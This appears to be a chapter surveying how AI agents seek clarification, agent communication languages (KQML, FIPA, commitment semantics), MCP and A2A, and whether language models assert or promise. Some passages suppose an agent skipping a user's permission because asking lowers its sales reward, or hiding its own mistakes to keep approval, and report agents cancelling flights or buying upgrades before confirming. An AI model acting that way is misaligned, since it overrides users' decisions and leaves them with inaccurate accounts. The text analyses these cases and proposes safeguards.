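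### What agents do when details are missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks, in which an early wrong guess can spoil many later steps. The tasks came from three existing test collections: MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code). A language model picked out pieces of information in each instruction, estimated how much an agent needed each one and how easily the agent could guess it, and then deleted one or two. For example, it deleted "to calculate the total earnings for each employee" from an instruction to use attendance and salary files.

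The researchers ran agents on the edited tasks to see which deletions mattered, and discarded edits that produced a different but complete task. They kept 285 versions, including some that agents could still complete reliably. The table shows the average share of tasks that models solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Test collection | Full instructions | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask |
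|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking restored more than half of the lost performance on MCP-Atlas but only about a fifth on TheAgentCompany. The size of the drops partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial run, so the figures do not measure how much ordinary vagueness hurts. The agents' instructions also warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Without that warning, they would probably have asked less.

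Even with the warning, agents differed greatly in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 asked something in 97% of its MCP-Atlas attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 was the most likely to ask too much and Gemini 3 Flash the most likely to ask too little. A language model judged the questions, and the most common fault it found was bundling several into one. Among attempts that included questions, it found badly formed ones in 97% of GPT-5.2's and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Depending on the model, 35% to 47% of attempts had questions aimed at the wrong thing, such as a detail the agent could have looked up.

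Vague wording could do more harm than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", Gemini 3 Flash solved 19% of the tasks, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. They suggest that an agent may notice that a detail is missing but make a confident guess about what a vague phrase means.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions across 300 attempts when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was very busy. Asking raised its progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The model therefore treated questions as a greater burden when the user was busy, even though no one had put a number on that burden.

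### Teaching agents to ask better questions

One way to improve questions is to reward a model for how much it learns from the answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of another agent. If G is the user's true goal and L its length in word fragments, the reward for a question was

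R = [log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)] ÷ L

In one example, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking how the customer would pay gave the agent a gift card number it needed and earned a reward of 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange they had already requested earned −0.05.

At first, the model got high rewards without learning to ask good questions, because the simulated user was so cooperative that "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" would bring out the next part of the goal. Deng and colleagues replaced this simulated user in training with a stricter one that answered vague questions with replies such as "No, that's all."

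Across five agent models handling retail and airline requests, the trained questioner raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked about twice as often and slightly lowered success. In a separate test, allowing more questions raised success at first, but then it levelled off or fell. With only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, some of these differences amount to a few tasks.

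An agent can learn more about a user's goal without making a better decision. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued questions by how much uncertainty they removed. On ambiguous factual queries, the two were similarly accurate when the first answer was final, but REVOIR asked fewer questions. In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a user's unstated preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%.

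An agent may also be unsure for reasons that the user can't help with. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separated doubt about what the user wants from doubt about whether the next action will work. At each step, the model rated both from 0 to 1, and had to ask for clarification if its doubt about the request reached 0.5. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks, leaving requests such as "put a mug somewhere". The table gives average F1 scores for five models. A high score requires asking about most of the vague tasks and few of the clear ones.

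| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One rating, remembered between steps | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Separate ratings | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Better-targeted questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Average success across Matsnev's five benchmarks fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.0% with separate ratings. Matsnev thinks the extra assessments used up reasoning needed for the task itself.

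The models were also overconfident, which would lead an agent using the value-of-information rule to undervalue the answer to a question. If the booking agent gave its preferred reading a probability of 0.95 when 0.7 was right, it would value acting now at 8.5 and the answer at only 1.5, when the answer is really worth 9.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) prompted a small model to decide for itself whether to ask, and it sought clarification on 33% of ambiguous financial questions and 41% of clear ones. After training that penalised both failing to ask when a question was ambiguous and asking when it was clear, the model sought clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. This training needed questions that people had already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

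### When the answer may not help

The calculation for the London booking assumed that the user knows the answer. If there is only a 50% chance that the user knows, and "I don't know" leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, the question is worth 4.5 instead of 9, which can still be a good enough reason to ask. But "I don't know" may also be informative. If it means that the user has no preference between the two Fridays, the user would be happy with either flight, and the agent no longer risks booking the wrong one.

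Users also give wrong answers. If the user's reply is right nine times out of ten, following it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the question is worth 6. The agent should be less sure of an unexpected answer. If the user says "next week", the agent should be only about 79% sure that this is right, because it started out thinking "this week" was more likely. It may be worth asking the user to confirm, or checking another source. In one of Deng and colleagues' cases, a customer said that travel insurance was already on a booking but not showing. The agent looked up the reservation and found no insurance.

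### Before an irreversible step

Acting first and letting the user object can be better than asking. Suppose the user always notices a wrong booking, and correcting it reduces the payoff from 10 to 8. Acting now is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so a question is worth at most 0.6. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether agents would take this into account. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on those corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more, at least with the small model used for this comparison.

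If a step cannot be undone, the agent has to ask before taking it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and only then told the user. Deng and colleagues report a similar mistake with a cabin upgrade. The customer had set a limit of $600 without saying whether it covered the upgrade or the whole trip, and the agent bought the upgrade before asking. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule about getting confirmation.

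Liu and colleagues measured this kind of judgement with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask about the other. A pair counts only if the agent gets both tasks right, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Stronger models have come out since, but the tested models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at knowing when to stop, so newer models' progress on other tests is weak evidence that they have improved at this.

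### An agent that would rather not hear "no"

The rule also assumes that the agent wants what the user wants. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for every upgrade it sells, whether or not the customer wants it, and there is a 30% chance the customer would say no if asked. Selling without asking is worth 10 to the agent, while asking first is worth only 7. Asking therefore has negative value for the agent, even if it takes no time or effort and would save the customer from a bad purchase.

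Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information cannot make the expected result worse when the agent considers the same actions before and after the answer. A refusal breaks that condition because it removes the agent's permission to act. An agent with its own reasons to go ahead can therefore calculate correctly and still avoid asking. Designers can address this by requiring confirmation for certain actions. LHAW can't show whether agents avoid questions for this reason, because its simulated users supply missing details and never refuse permission.

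### Volunteering bad news

An agent can decide whether to tell the user something with a similar calculation, by estimating how much the message would improve the user's decisions. Suppose that after booking the flight, the agent realises there is a one-in-ten chance that it chose the wrong date. If the date is wrong and the user finds out at the airport, the result is −20. If the agent speaks up now, the user can check the date and, if needed, change the flight at a loss of 2, which leaves a result of 8. The warning is therefore worth 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, and the agent should send it if the user would lose less than that by reading it and checking the date.

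Bad news is usually less useful the later it arrives. Once the fare can't be changed, the news may only help the user prepare for the loss. The agents that reported a failed rebooking after cancelling the original flight told the truth, but too late for the user to keep the seat. Stopping work without telling the user is no better, and Liu and colleagues did not count it as a success. In one of their tasks, an agent had to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document, but the official registry listed the approved version as 2025. To pass, the agent had to refuse or ask about the conflict, and writing the briefing while mentioning a doubt was not enough.

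An agent may also have a reason to withhold bad news, particularly about its own mistakes. If its training rewarded user approval, it might judge that admitting to a wrong date would lose more approval than the warning is worth. As with permission, a designer can require the agent to report certain events even if it calculates that silence is better. The list of required reports should be short, since a user who gets a warning about every trivial doubt may stop reading them. But once users expect to hear about serious problems, they will take silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong.

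## What does a message mean when nobody can inspect the sender's mind?

Suppose a hospital's purchasing program asks a supplier's program about door locks and gets the reply "50 locks by Friday, $2,000." The supplier's program may be making an offer, giving an estimate or reporting what another customer paid. A company that wrote both programs could settle the question in the code, but these programs come from two companies that won't show each other their code. The programs therefore need agreed rules for marking what kind of act a message is and for what follows from each kind.

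### Labels for messages

Agent languages label a message with a performative, a word for the kind of act it performs, such as "inform" or "request". In the early 1990s, a US defence research programme produced one of the first such languages, KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language). In *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, Finin, Fritzson and colleagues describe it as both a message format and a protocol for handling messages. To report rain, a program sends the performative "tell", the names of the sender and receiver, and the content "raining". A program uses "advertise" to announce which messages it will handle.

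According to *The KQML Language*, a community of programs could add its own performatives if its members agreed on how to interpret them. Several dialects developed, and programs from different projects often could not interpret each other's messages.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities, tried to prevent this with a stricter standard, FIPA-ACL. In its *ACL Message Structure Specification*, FIPA (2002) lists 13 parts that a message can have:

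| Purpose | Parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of act | performative | request |
| Participants | sender, receiver, reply-to | hospital's agent, supplier's agent |
| Content | content | deliver 50 locks |
| How to read the content | language, encoding, ontology | a vocabulary that defines "lock" |
| Place in the conversation | protocol, conversation-id, reply-with, in-reply-to, reply-by | order 567, reply by noon |

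The only required field in a FIPA message is the performative, which names the type of act, such as a request. FIPA advised developers to use its messages within set protocols, such as a request followed by an agreement or refusal. It called relying on the definitions of the acts alone "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

### What FIPA means by "inform"

FIPA took those definitions from the tradition of Cohen and Perrault, in which communicative acts depend on what agents believe and want. In the *Communicative Act Library Specification*, FIPA (2002) defines 22 acts. A program need not support them all, but it must use those it does support as FIPA defines them. When agent i informs agent j that φ, the definition is:

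- **Condition on the sender:** B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
- **Intended effect:** B_j φ

B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j either believes φ or believes it is false, and Uif_j φ means that j is unsure about φ but leans one way. The sender, i, must therefore believe φ and must not believe that the receiver, j, already has a view about it. The sender sends the message so that the receiver will come to believe φ. FIPA does not guarantee this effect, because the receiver may not trust the sender's sincerity or reliability.

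If the sender thinks the receiver is unsure but leans towards φ, it should use "confirm" instead. If it thinks the receiver wrongly believes φ or leans towards it, it should use "disconfirm". These distinctions suit an agent that is correcting another's beliefs, but they can make business dealings harder. After some haggling, the supplier's agent may want to close the deal with "So the price is $2,000." It cannot use "inform", because it believes the hospital's agent already knows the price.

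FIPA builds its other acts from "inform", "confirm", "disconfirm" and "request", which gives "agree" an odd meaning. To agree to deliver the locks is to inform the other agent that one intends to deliver them. If the supplier's agent agrees on Monday and drops the intention on Tuesday, its message was true when sent, and nothing in the definition makes the agent responsible for failing to deliver. Cohen and Perrault's theory had the same gap.

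FIPA also assumed that senders are sincere. In a footnote, it acknowledged that an agent might sometimes not want to be sincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but it put such cases outside the specification's scope. That is a serious limitation for agents that bargain on behalf of rival companies.

### Why private beliefs make a poor standard

The computer scientist Munindar Singh attacked this way of defining messages in 1998, before FIPA had made its definitions final. His argument runs as follows:

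1. Programs from different makers can rely on each other's messages only if they all follow a common standard.
2. A standard is useful only if someone can test whether a program complies with it. When a deal goes wrong, the parties need to know which program was at fault.
3. In an open system, where anyone may bring a program, outsiders cannot determine what a program believes or intends.
4. If the meaning of "inform" depends on the sender's beliefs, outsiders therefore cannot test whether a program is using it correctly.
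5. So a definition based on beliefs cannot serve as a standard for an open system.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Companies keep their code secret, but Singh goes further in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, saying that current theories do not uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even for someone who knows how the agent works. Most programs have no list labelled "beliefs", and two programs with identical lists may still act differently because the rest of their code differs.

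Also in 1998, Michael Wooldridge's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* made the demand for testing more precise: a definition is verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. One way to make a mental term verifiable is to define it by the program's internal state, as Halpern and Moses did for knowledge. By that definition, a program knows that the locks are in stock if they are in stock in every possible situation that would leave the program in its present state. An inspector with the code could check this, at least for a simple program, but the hospital could not because it does not have the supplier's code.

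Defenders of mental definitions had reasons for them. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, which predates Singh's criticism, promoted ARTIMIS, a system that reasoned about communication and cooperation. Its developers said this reasoning made conversations flexible and let new services join without anyone specifying how each related to the others. These are good reasons to build an agent that reasons about beliefs, but they do not help an outsider check what the agent believes.

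People often establish what someone believed from evidence, as courts do in fraud cases, and Singh accepts that contradictory statements can expose insincerity. But investigating after the fact is slow and may be inconclusive, so it is a poor way to test ordinary messages.

As a compromise, *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* keeps FIPA's acts but accepts Singh's main point. It defines the acts through attitudes that agents have publicly expressed, so anyone who saw the messages can check whether an agent expressed them.

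Nine researchers, including Singh, agreed in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011) that FIPA's definitions were unsuitable for open systems. Several of them had developed alternatives, so their agreement is not very surprising. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, is better evidence because its developers adopted message types based on FIPA's but did not implement the definitions that went with them.

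### Meaning as a public commitment

Singh's alternative is the social commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one party to another. Later researchers often write it with a condition:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

This means the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. Singh also names the group in which the commitment exists, such as a marketplace, because the group's rules may determine what a message does.

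Singh borrowed from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes three kinds of claim at once, any of which the hearer may challenge. Singh treats each claim as a commitment:

| Act | Claim about the world | Claim about the sender's mind | Claim about the sender's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | The content is true | The sender believes it | The sender has reason to know it |
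| Promise | The sender will do it | The sender intends to do it | The sender is able to do it |
| Permit | The receiver may do it | The sender does not intend to prevent it | The sender can release the receiver from any commitment not to do it |
| Declare | The content is true | The sender intends it | The sender's saying so makes it true |

Requests and prohibitions work differently because the sender wants the receiver to take on a commitment. Someone who makes a request claims that the receiver has already agreed to accept such requests, while someone who forbids an act claims the power to bind the receiver immediately.

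These claims resemble Searle's conditions and still include belief and intention. But under FIPA's definition, it is unclear what act an agent has performed if it sends an "inform" whose content it does not believe. For Singh, the agent has informed the receiver and is committed to something it does not believe. The receiver may never discover the insincerity, but can hold the sender to the claim about the world.

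Singh compares this to an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the bidder had in mind. The definitions can be changed in this way without new labels. Fornara, Vigano and Colombetti (2004) proposed a library of acts that is compatible in form with FIPA's but defines each act by its effect on commitments.

### A purchase, message by message

A conditional commitment becomes active when its condition comes true. The debtor then discharges it by bringing about the result, or breaks it by missing the deadline. The creditor may release the debtor, and the debtor may pass the task to someone else. The debtor may also cancel the commitment, but the group's rules can require something in return, such as a refund.

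In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) describe the basic commitments in a sale. An offer commits the seller, and acceptance commits the buyer to paying and obliges the seller to supply the goods. The table applies this to the locks, with S for the supplier and H for the hospital.

| Time | Message or event | Commitments afterwards |
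|---|---|---|
| Monday | H asks for a price | None |
| Monday | S offers 50 locks by Friday for $2,000, payable by Thursday, if H accepts by Tuesday noon | C(S, H, H accepts by Tuesday noon, locks arrive by Friday) |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | H accepts | S must deliver by Friday, and H must pay by Thursday |
| Wednesday | H pays | H has discharged its commitment, and S must still deliver |
| End of Friday | No locks have arrived | S has broken its commitment |

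We can tell that the supplier broke its commitment without knowing whether its agent ever meant to deliver. If the supplier had replied on Monday with an estimate, it would not have made a commitment, so the same missing delivery would not have broken one.

The terms also determine what happens if the hospital fails to pay. In the table, the hospital would have broken its commitment on Thursday, but the supplier would still have had to deliver. The supplier could have avoided this by offering C(S, H, H pays by Thursday, locks arrive by Friday). Its commitment to deliver would then have become active only if the hospital paid.

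The trace assumes that both sides see the same messages in the same order. Suppose the supplier withdraws its offer just as the hospital accepts it, and the two messages cross. The hospital's record then shows an accepted offer, while the supplier's shows a withdrawn one. Chopra and colleagues note that messages can leave two parties with different views of who is committed, even in a simple purchase. Designers have to add rules for such cases, such as making a withdrawal take effect only when the buyer receives it.

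Silence is also ambiguous, because a seller who has received no payment cannot tell whether the buyer never sent it or the message is still on its way. Chopra, Christie and Singh describe software that can remind the buyer daily, up to five times. Commitments make a breach observable in principle, but the parties still need receipts or a shared record to prove one.

### What commitments leave out

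An observer cannot tell from a list of commitments why the supplier made its offer or whether it will deliver. Frank Dignum, one of the nine researchers, objected that commitment-based definitions only move the problem, because nobody has said how commitments affect what agents do. Amit Chopra replied that commitments are meant to determine when an agent has failed to comply, not to predict what it will do, and that how an agent acts on its commitments is left to its design.

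Chopra's reply is reasonable, but it means a designer needs both kinds of theory. To decide whether to make an offer, the supplier's agent has to estimate what the hospital wants and believes, as Cohen and Perrault's planner did. The hospital can judge the supplier by its commitments without knowing that reasoning.

Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis doubted that commitment is the right basis for the meaning of statements. When someone says that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, "ought" expresses an expectation rather than an obligation. They think a statement "ought" to be true in a similar sense, because a statement that works as it should is a reliable sign of how things are. On their view, conventions make communication possible, and commitments matter only for some acts, such as promising. Singh replied that agents can also commit to standing by what they have said,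 and that they adopt a community's conventions by committing to them. This does not fully answer the objection, because agents already need some convention to recognise a commitment.

An agent can also fulfil every commitment and still behave badly. Jamal Bentahar pointed out that an agent may fulfil its commitments through unauthorised actions. For example, a supplier that delivers stolen locks on Friday has kept its commitment to the hospital.

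A short list of acts cannot cover everything that people do with messages. A price "quote" may report the last trade on a stock exchange or make a firm offer in a shop. Singh therefore proposed that each community of users define its own messages by their effects on commitments. But a program built for one marketplace may then misunderstand messages in another.

### What A2A and MCP settle

Most language-model agents use ordinary language, so their designers need fewer special message types, but they still need a way to connect agents from different companies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) compares these and seven other protocols, using documents consulted in mid-2025.

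| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent connects to | Tools and data | Other agents |
| What it sends | Structured data | Text and structured data |
| Memory of the exchange | None in the core protocol | Continues across messages |
| How it finds the other side | It must already know the address | A description called an Agent Card, which a registry may list |
| Message formats | Several, set in advance | Several, set in advance |

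In MCP, a tool's description lists the inputs it needs, and a well-formed call runs the tool. A2A has to support longer exchanges, in which one agent gives another a task, follows its progress and receives the results. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, observe that A2A's task requests, status updates and result deliveries already correspond to different communicative acts. They propose an explicit list of such acts, including "agree", "refuse" and "propose", much like FIPA's.

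Fleming and colleagues worry more about content. A travel agent can send a well-formed request for a flight to New York without saying which airport. The researchers tested a remedy in which the receiving model checks each request against a list of required details or possible meanings, and asks about whatever is unclear. On ambiguous general-knowledge questions, Claude Sonnet was right 35% of the time when it had to guess, 44% when it could decide whether to ask, and 52% with the checking system. On ambiguous flight bookings, the figures were 0%, 67% and 72%.

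The checking system had an advantage on the general-knowledge questions because it was given a list of possible meanings. Without the list, its accuracy in a smaller sample fell from 51% to 35%, close to guessing. Removing the list made no difference on ambiguous flight bookings, probably because a model can detect that a request doesn't name an airline without seeing a list of airlines. The simulated user also always gave the correct answer.

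Even if both agents know exactly which flight they are discussing, they may disagree about what "I'll hold two seats until noon" commits the airline to. Agreed formats and vocabularies do not settle that. Sander and colleagues found that privacy safeguards, compliance checks and the enforcement of policies were widely missing from all nine protocols. Two of the nine, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol, let agents negotiate new message formats as they go. (Conventions that agents invent for themselves raise problems of their own.)

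### An attempt to restore defined meanings

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) brought performatives and commitments back for language-model agents. The agents share a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. In the paper's system for industrial maintenance, the items include symptoms, faults and repair procedures. An agent sends a request to start at a particular bearing in the graph and follow the links marked "addressed by", rather than asking another agent to "find the repair procedure for the bearing".

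Each performative creates a commitment that others can check. When an agent informs another of a result, it commits to that result being in the graph, and the receiver can verify this by running the same search. An agent that receives a request is committed to returning the result or an error report.

The researchers compared G2CP with three alternatives on 500 synthetic queries about a hydraulic press. All four systems had access to the same graph.

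| System | Correct answers | Average tokens between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents, free text | 67% | 2,847 |
| Several agents, structured data (JSON) | 74% | 2,134 |
| One agent | 71% | 1,456 |
| Several agents, G2CP | 90% | 768 |

A token is a word or word fragment. The single agent had no other agents to communicate with, so its figure is not directly comparable. G2CP correctly diagnosed 18 of 21 real maintenance cases from two companies, compared with 11 for the free-text agents.

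Clearer messages cannot fully explain G2CP's gain over free text, because G2CP also beat the single agent, which had nobody to misunderstand, by 19 percentage points. Part of the improvement probably came from making the agents search the graph in a more disciplined way. Removing the instruction for how many links to follow lowered accuracy to 74%.

G2CP also avoids the problem that worried Singh, because its agents work in one system and share one graph. A hospital and its supplier would first have to agree on whose graph to trust. An "inform" message in G2CP commits the sender only to what the graph contains, so a message that repeats an error in the graph still passes the check. In one of the three real cases that G2CP got wrong, the machine had a custom part that was missing from the graph.

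### Do language models assert or promise?

A FIPA agent performs a communicative act by sending a message with the right label. Language-model agents mostly send sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether a model that writes "The locks are in stock" has asserted anything.

Grice's account of meaning requires an intention that the audience can recognise, and sceptics argue that a system that predicts words may have none. In John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, explains that critics extend this argument by arranging language in layers, with grammar at the bottom, meaning above it and use at the top. If a model handles only the form of language, they argue, it cannot reach meaning or use. Gvoždiak doubts that the layers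 are so separate, especially in systems that learn from examples of language use instead of following explicit rules.

The objection from intention is also weaker for agents than for simple chatbots. An agent that keeps contacting suppliers until the locks arrive, and then stops, meets much of Cohen and Levesque's definition of intending to get them. It may still lack the more specific intention that Grice required.

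An insincere promise is still a promise, so insincerity alone would not stop a model from promising. A sceptic who denies that models can promise has to argue that a model has no beliefs or intentions for its words to express or misrepresent, and is therefore neither sincere nor insincere. The strength of this argument depends on what researchers find inside models.

A lack of accountability is the best reason to deny that models make promises. A person who breaks a promise may lose money or other people's trust. A language model has no money of its own and may have no record of the conversation the next day. Its developer may withdraw it before the promise is due. It can produce the words "I will refund you", but it is hard to see how it could have the obligation that makes those words a promise. Assertion seems to require less accountability, because a hearer can use a statement as evidence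 even if nobody can punish the speaker.

The argument that models make assertions rests partly on this function. People ask models questions, rely on the answers and complain when the answers are wrong. Jones and Artikis suggested learning from biologists who study animal signals, such as alarm calls. These biologists can analyse how reliable a call is, and what the caller and hearer gain from it, without deciding whether the animal has intentions. But a thermometer also gives reliable information without asserting anything, so function alone doesn't show that models make assertions.

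Gvoždiak describes Reto Gubelmann's view that words get their meaning from a community's practices, which leave traces in the text that models learn from. On this view, a model that follows those practices uses words with their ordinary meanings. Gvoždiak himself thinks the rational speech act model suits language models better than Grice's theory does, because it describes speakers as optimising their choice of words. Neither view shows that a model takes responsibility for what it says.

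In *Chatting with Bots* (2024), Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne saw weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They proposed that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which have some but not all of the features of assertion. They drew on how children come to assert things, which suggests that assertion develops gradually. This explains why "Did the chatbot assert it?" can lack a clear answer, but it does not settle who must pay if someone relies on false information from a chatbot.

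### Who answers for an agent's words?

A customer may not need to know whether the model made a promise. If a company puts an agent in charge of its sales, the agent's message may count as the company's act, much as a clerk's letter does. The company is then the debtor in any resulting commitment. Singh gives a similar example, in which pressing "submit" on a shopping site counts as authorising a charge, whatever the customer believed or intended.

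Williams and Bayne rejected the related idea that a chatbot is a proxy and its assertions are really someone else's. A company can be responsible for a statement without having asserted it. Perhaps nobody at the company knew or believed what the chatbot said.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, reached that result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). When Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives, it told him that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

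Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned misleading information, not a contract made by an agent.

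Since 2000, the federal E-SIGN Act has barred US courts from denying a contract legal effect just because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound. The Act leaves open the hardest question, which is when an agent's action is attributable to that person.

Suppose the hospital told its agent to spend no more than $1,500, and the agent accepted the supplier's offer of $2,000. If the supplier was entitled to assume that the agent had authority, the hospital owes the money and may have a complaint against whoever built the agent. If not, the supplier bears the risk, and careful suppliers will ask for proof of an agent's spending limit before shipping. A marketplace could require each agent to show this proof with its first order, so that both sides know beforehand whom an acceptance binds.

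## How do messages let separate agents act as a team?

Members of a team want the same thing, but they still need messages because each sees only part of the situation and may learn something that changes what the others should do. By contrast, a hospital and its supplier can trade without sharing a goal, because each only has to keep its commitments to the other.

### A convoy and ordinary traffic

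Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, would not call drivers on a busy road a team, even though the drivers act at the same time and coordinate by following signs and rules. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy are a team.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that two agents need more to act as a team than for each to intend to do their part as long as the other does, and for both to know this. Suppose Ann is driving ahead of Ben to lead him until he knows his way home. If she realises that she doesn't know where he lives, she has to give up her intention to lead him, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. The convoy can also break up when neither has learned that the plan can't work. If Ben pulls over with engine trouble, Ann may conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Even if she would wait, Ben may fear that she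 wouldn't, and so avoid stopping.

Levesque and colleagues wanted a definition of shared commitment that would hold despite such misunderstandings. They started from the persistent goal, which an agent drops only when it believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. Simply replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" doesn't extend this definition to a team, because the result fails whenever one member can learn something privately. If Ann alone discovers that the goal is impossible, she has to drop it, but under this definition she and her teammate both keep the goal until they mutually believe it is impossible.

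Their solution uses a weaker kind of goal. Ann has a weak goal that P if one of these is true:

- She does not believe P yet, and wants it to become true.
- She believes P is true, and wants this to be mutually believed.
- She believes P will never be true, and wants this to be mutually believed.

Ann and Ben then have a joint persistent goal that P, for a reason Q, if they meet three conditions:

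1. They mutually believe that P is false now.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want P to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has at least a weak goal that P, and this continues until they mutually believe that P is true, that P will never be true or that Q is false.

Under this definition, each partner has a duty to tell the other when the joint goal ends. When Ann discovers that she can't lead Ben home, she stops wanting to, so they no longer have a joint persistent goal. But by condition 3, she keeps a weak goal until they agree on the goal's status. She no longer wants P and doesn't believe it is true, which leaves only the third kind of weak goal. She must therefore want Ben to know that the goal is impossible, and keep wanting this until they mutually believe it. By the same argument, Ben has to signal when he recognises his street.

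*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the theory as also requiring agents to tell the others when a goal has become pointless. The 1990 definition handles this case less well. If Ann learns that Ben has sold the house, she has no weak goal of making that known, because none of the three kinds of weak goal includes the reason Q. Read literally, the definition has her keep leading him there until they both know the trip is pointless.

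The duty to tell makes it reasonable for each driver to carry on despite doubts about the other. Ben may waste some effort, but he can count on Ann to tell him if the goal is hopeless. If both gave up at the first suspicion, the convoy would break up. The theory also explains why contracts usually specify something to deliver, since a party has to show the other that it has done the work.

Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach mutual belief, which unreliable messages cannot guarantee. Their definition also requires complete trust. If Ben suspects that Ann doesn't share the goal, they have no joint commitment, even if she does. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no way to recognise a true commitment or avoid deception.

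### SharedPlans and the freedom to leave

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) gives a more detailed account of how a team divides its work. In its example, Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagne and they make dessert together. Their SharedPlan consists of mutual belief about at least part of a recipe, plans for the separate parts, and each cook's intentions that the dinner succeed and that the other cook succeed. Neither needs to know the details of the other's dish. But if Kate sees that they both need the same pan, her intention that Dan succeed gives her a reason to tell him.

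Grosz and Kraus think the joint-intentions theory makes the duty to tell too rigid. In their account, a cook who fails at one dish but still wants the dinner to succeed will report the failure if that would help. A cook who abandons the dinner may say nothing, unless they have another reason to explain, such as wanting to be invited to cook again. Their account probably describes people better, but the rigid duty is more useful to a designer who wants agents to report failures reliably.

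### When is it worth telling the team?

Neither theory includes a penalty for sending messages, but Pynadath and Tambe's model does. In their model, every member of a team has the same reward. At each step, the agents make separate observations, may send messages and then act. The team's reward depends on the state of the world and everyone's actions, with a penalty subtracted for messages. As with a question to a user, an agent should send a message only if it improves later actions enough to outweigh the penalty.

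In their main example, an escort helicopter destroys an enemy radar somewhere along the route of a transport helicopter. The transport must fly low and slowly until it knows the radar is gone. It may notice the destruction itself, or the escort may send it a message.

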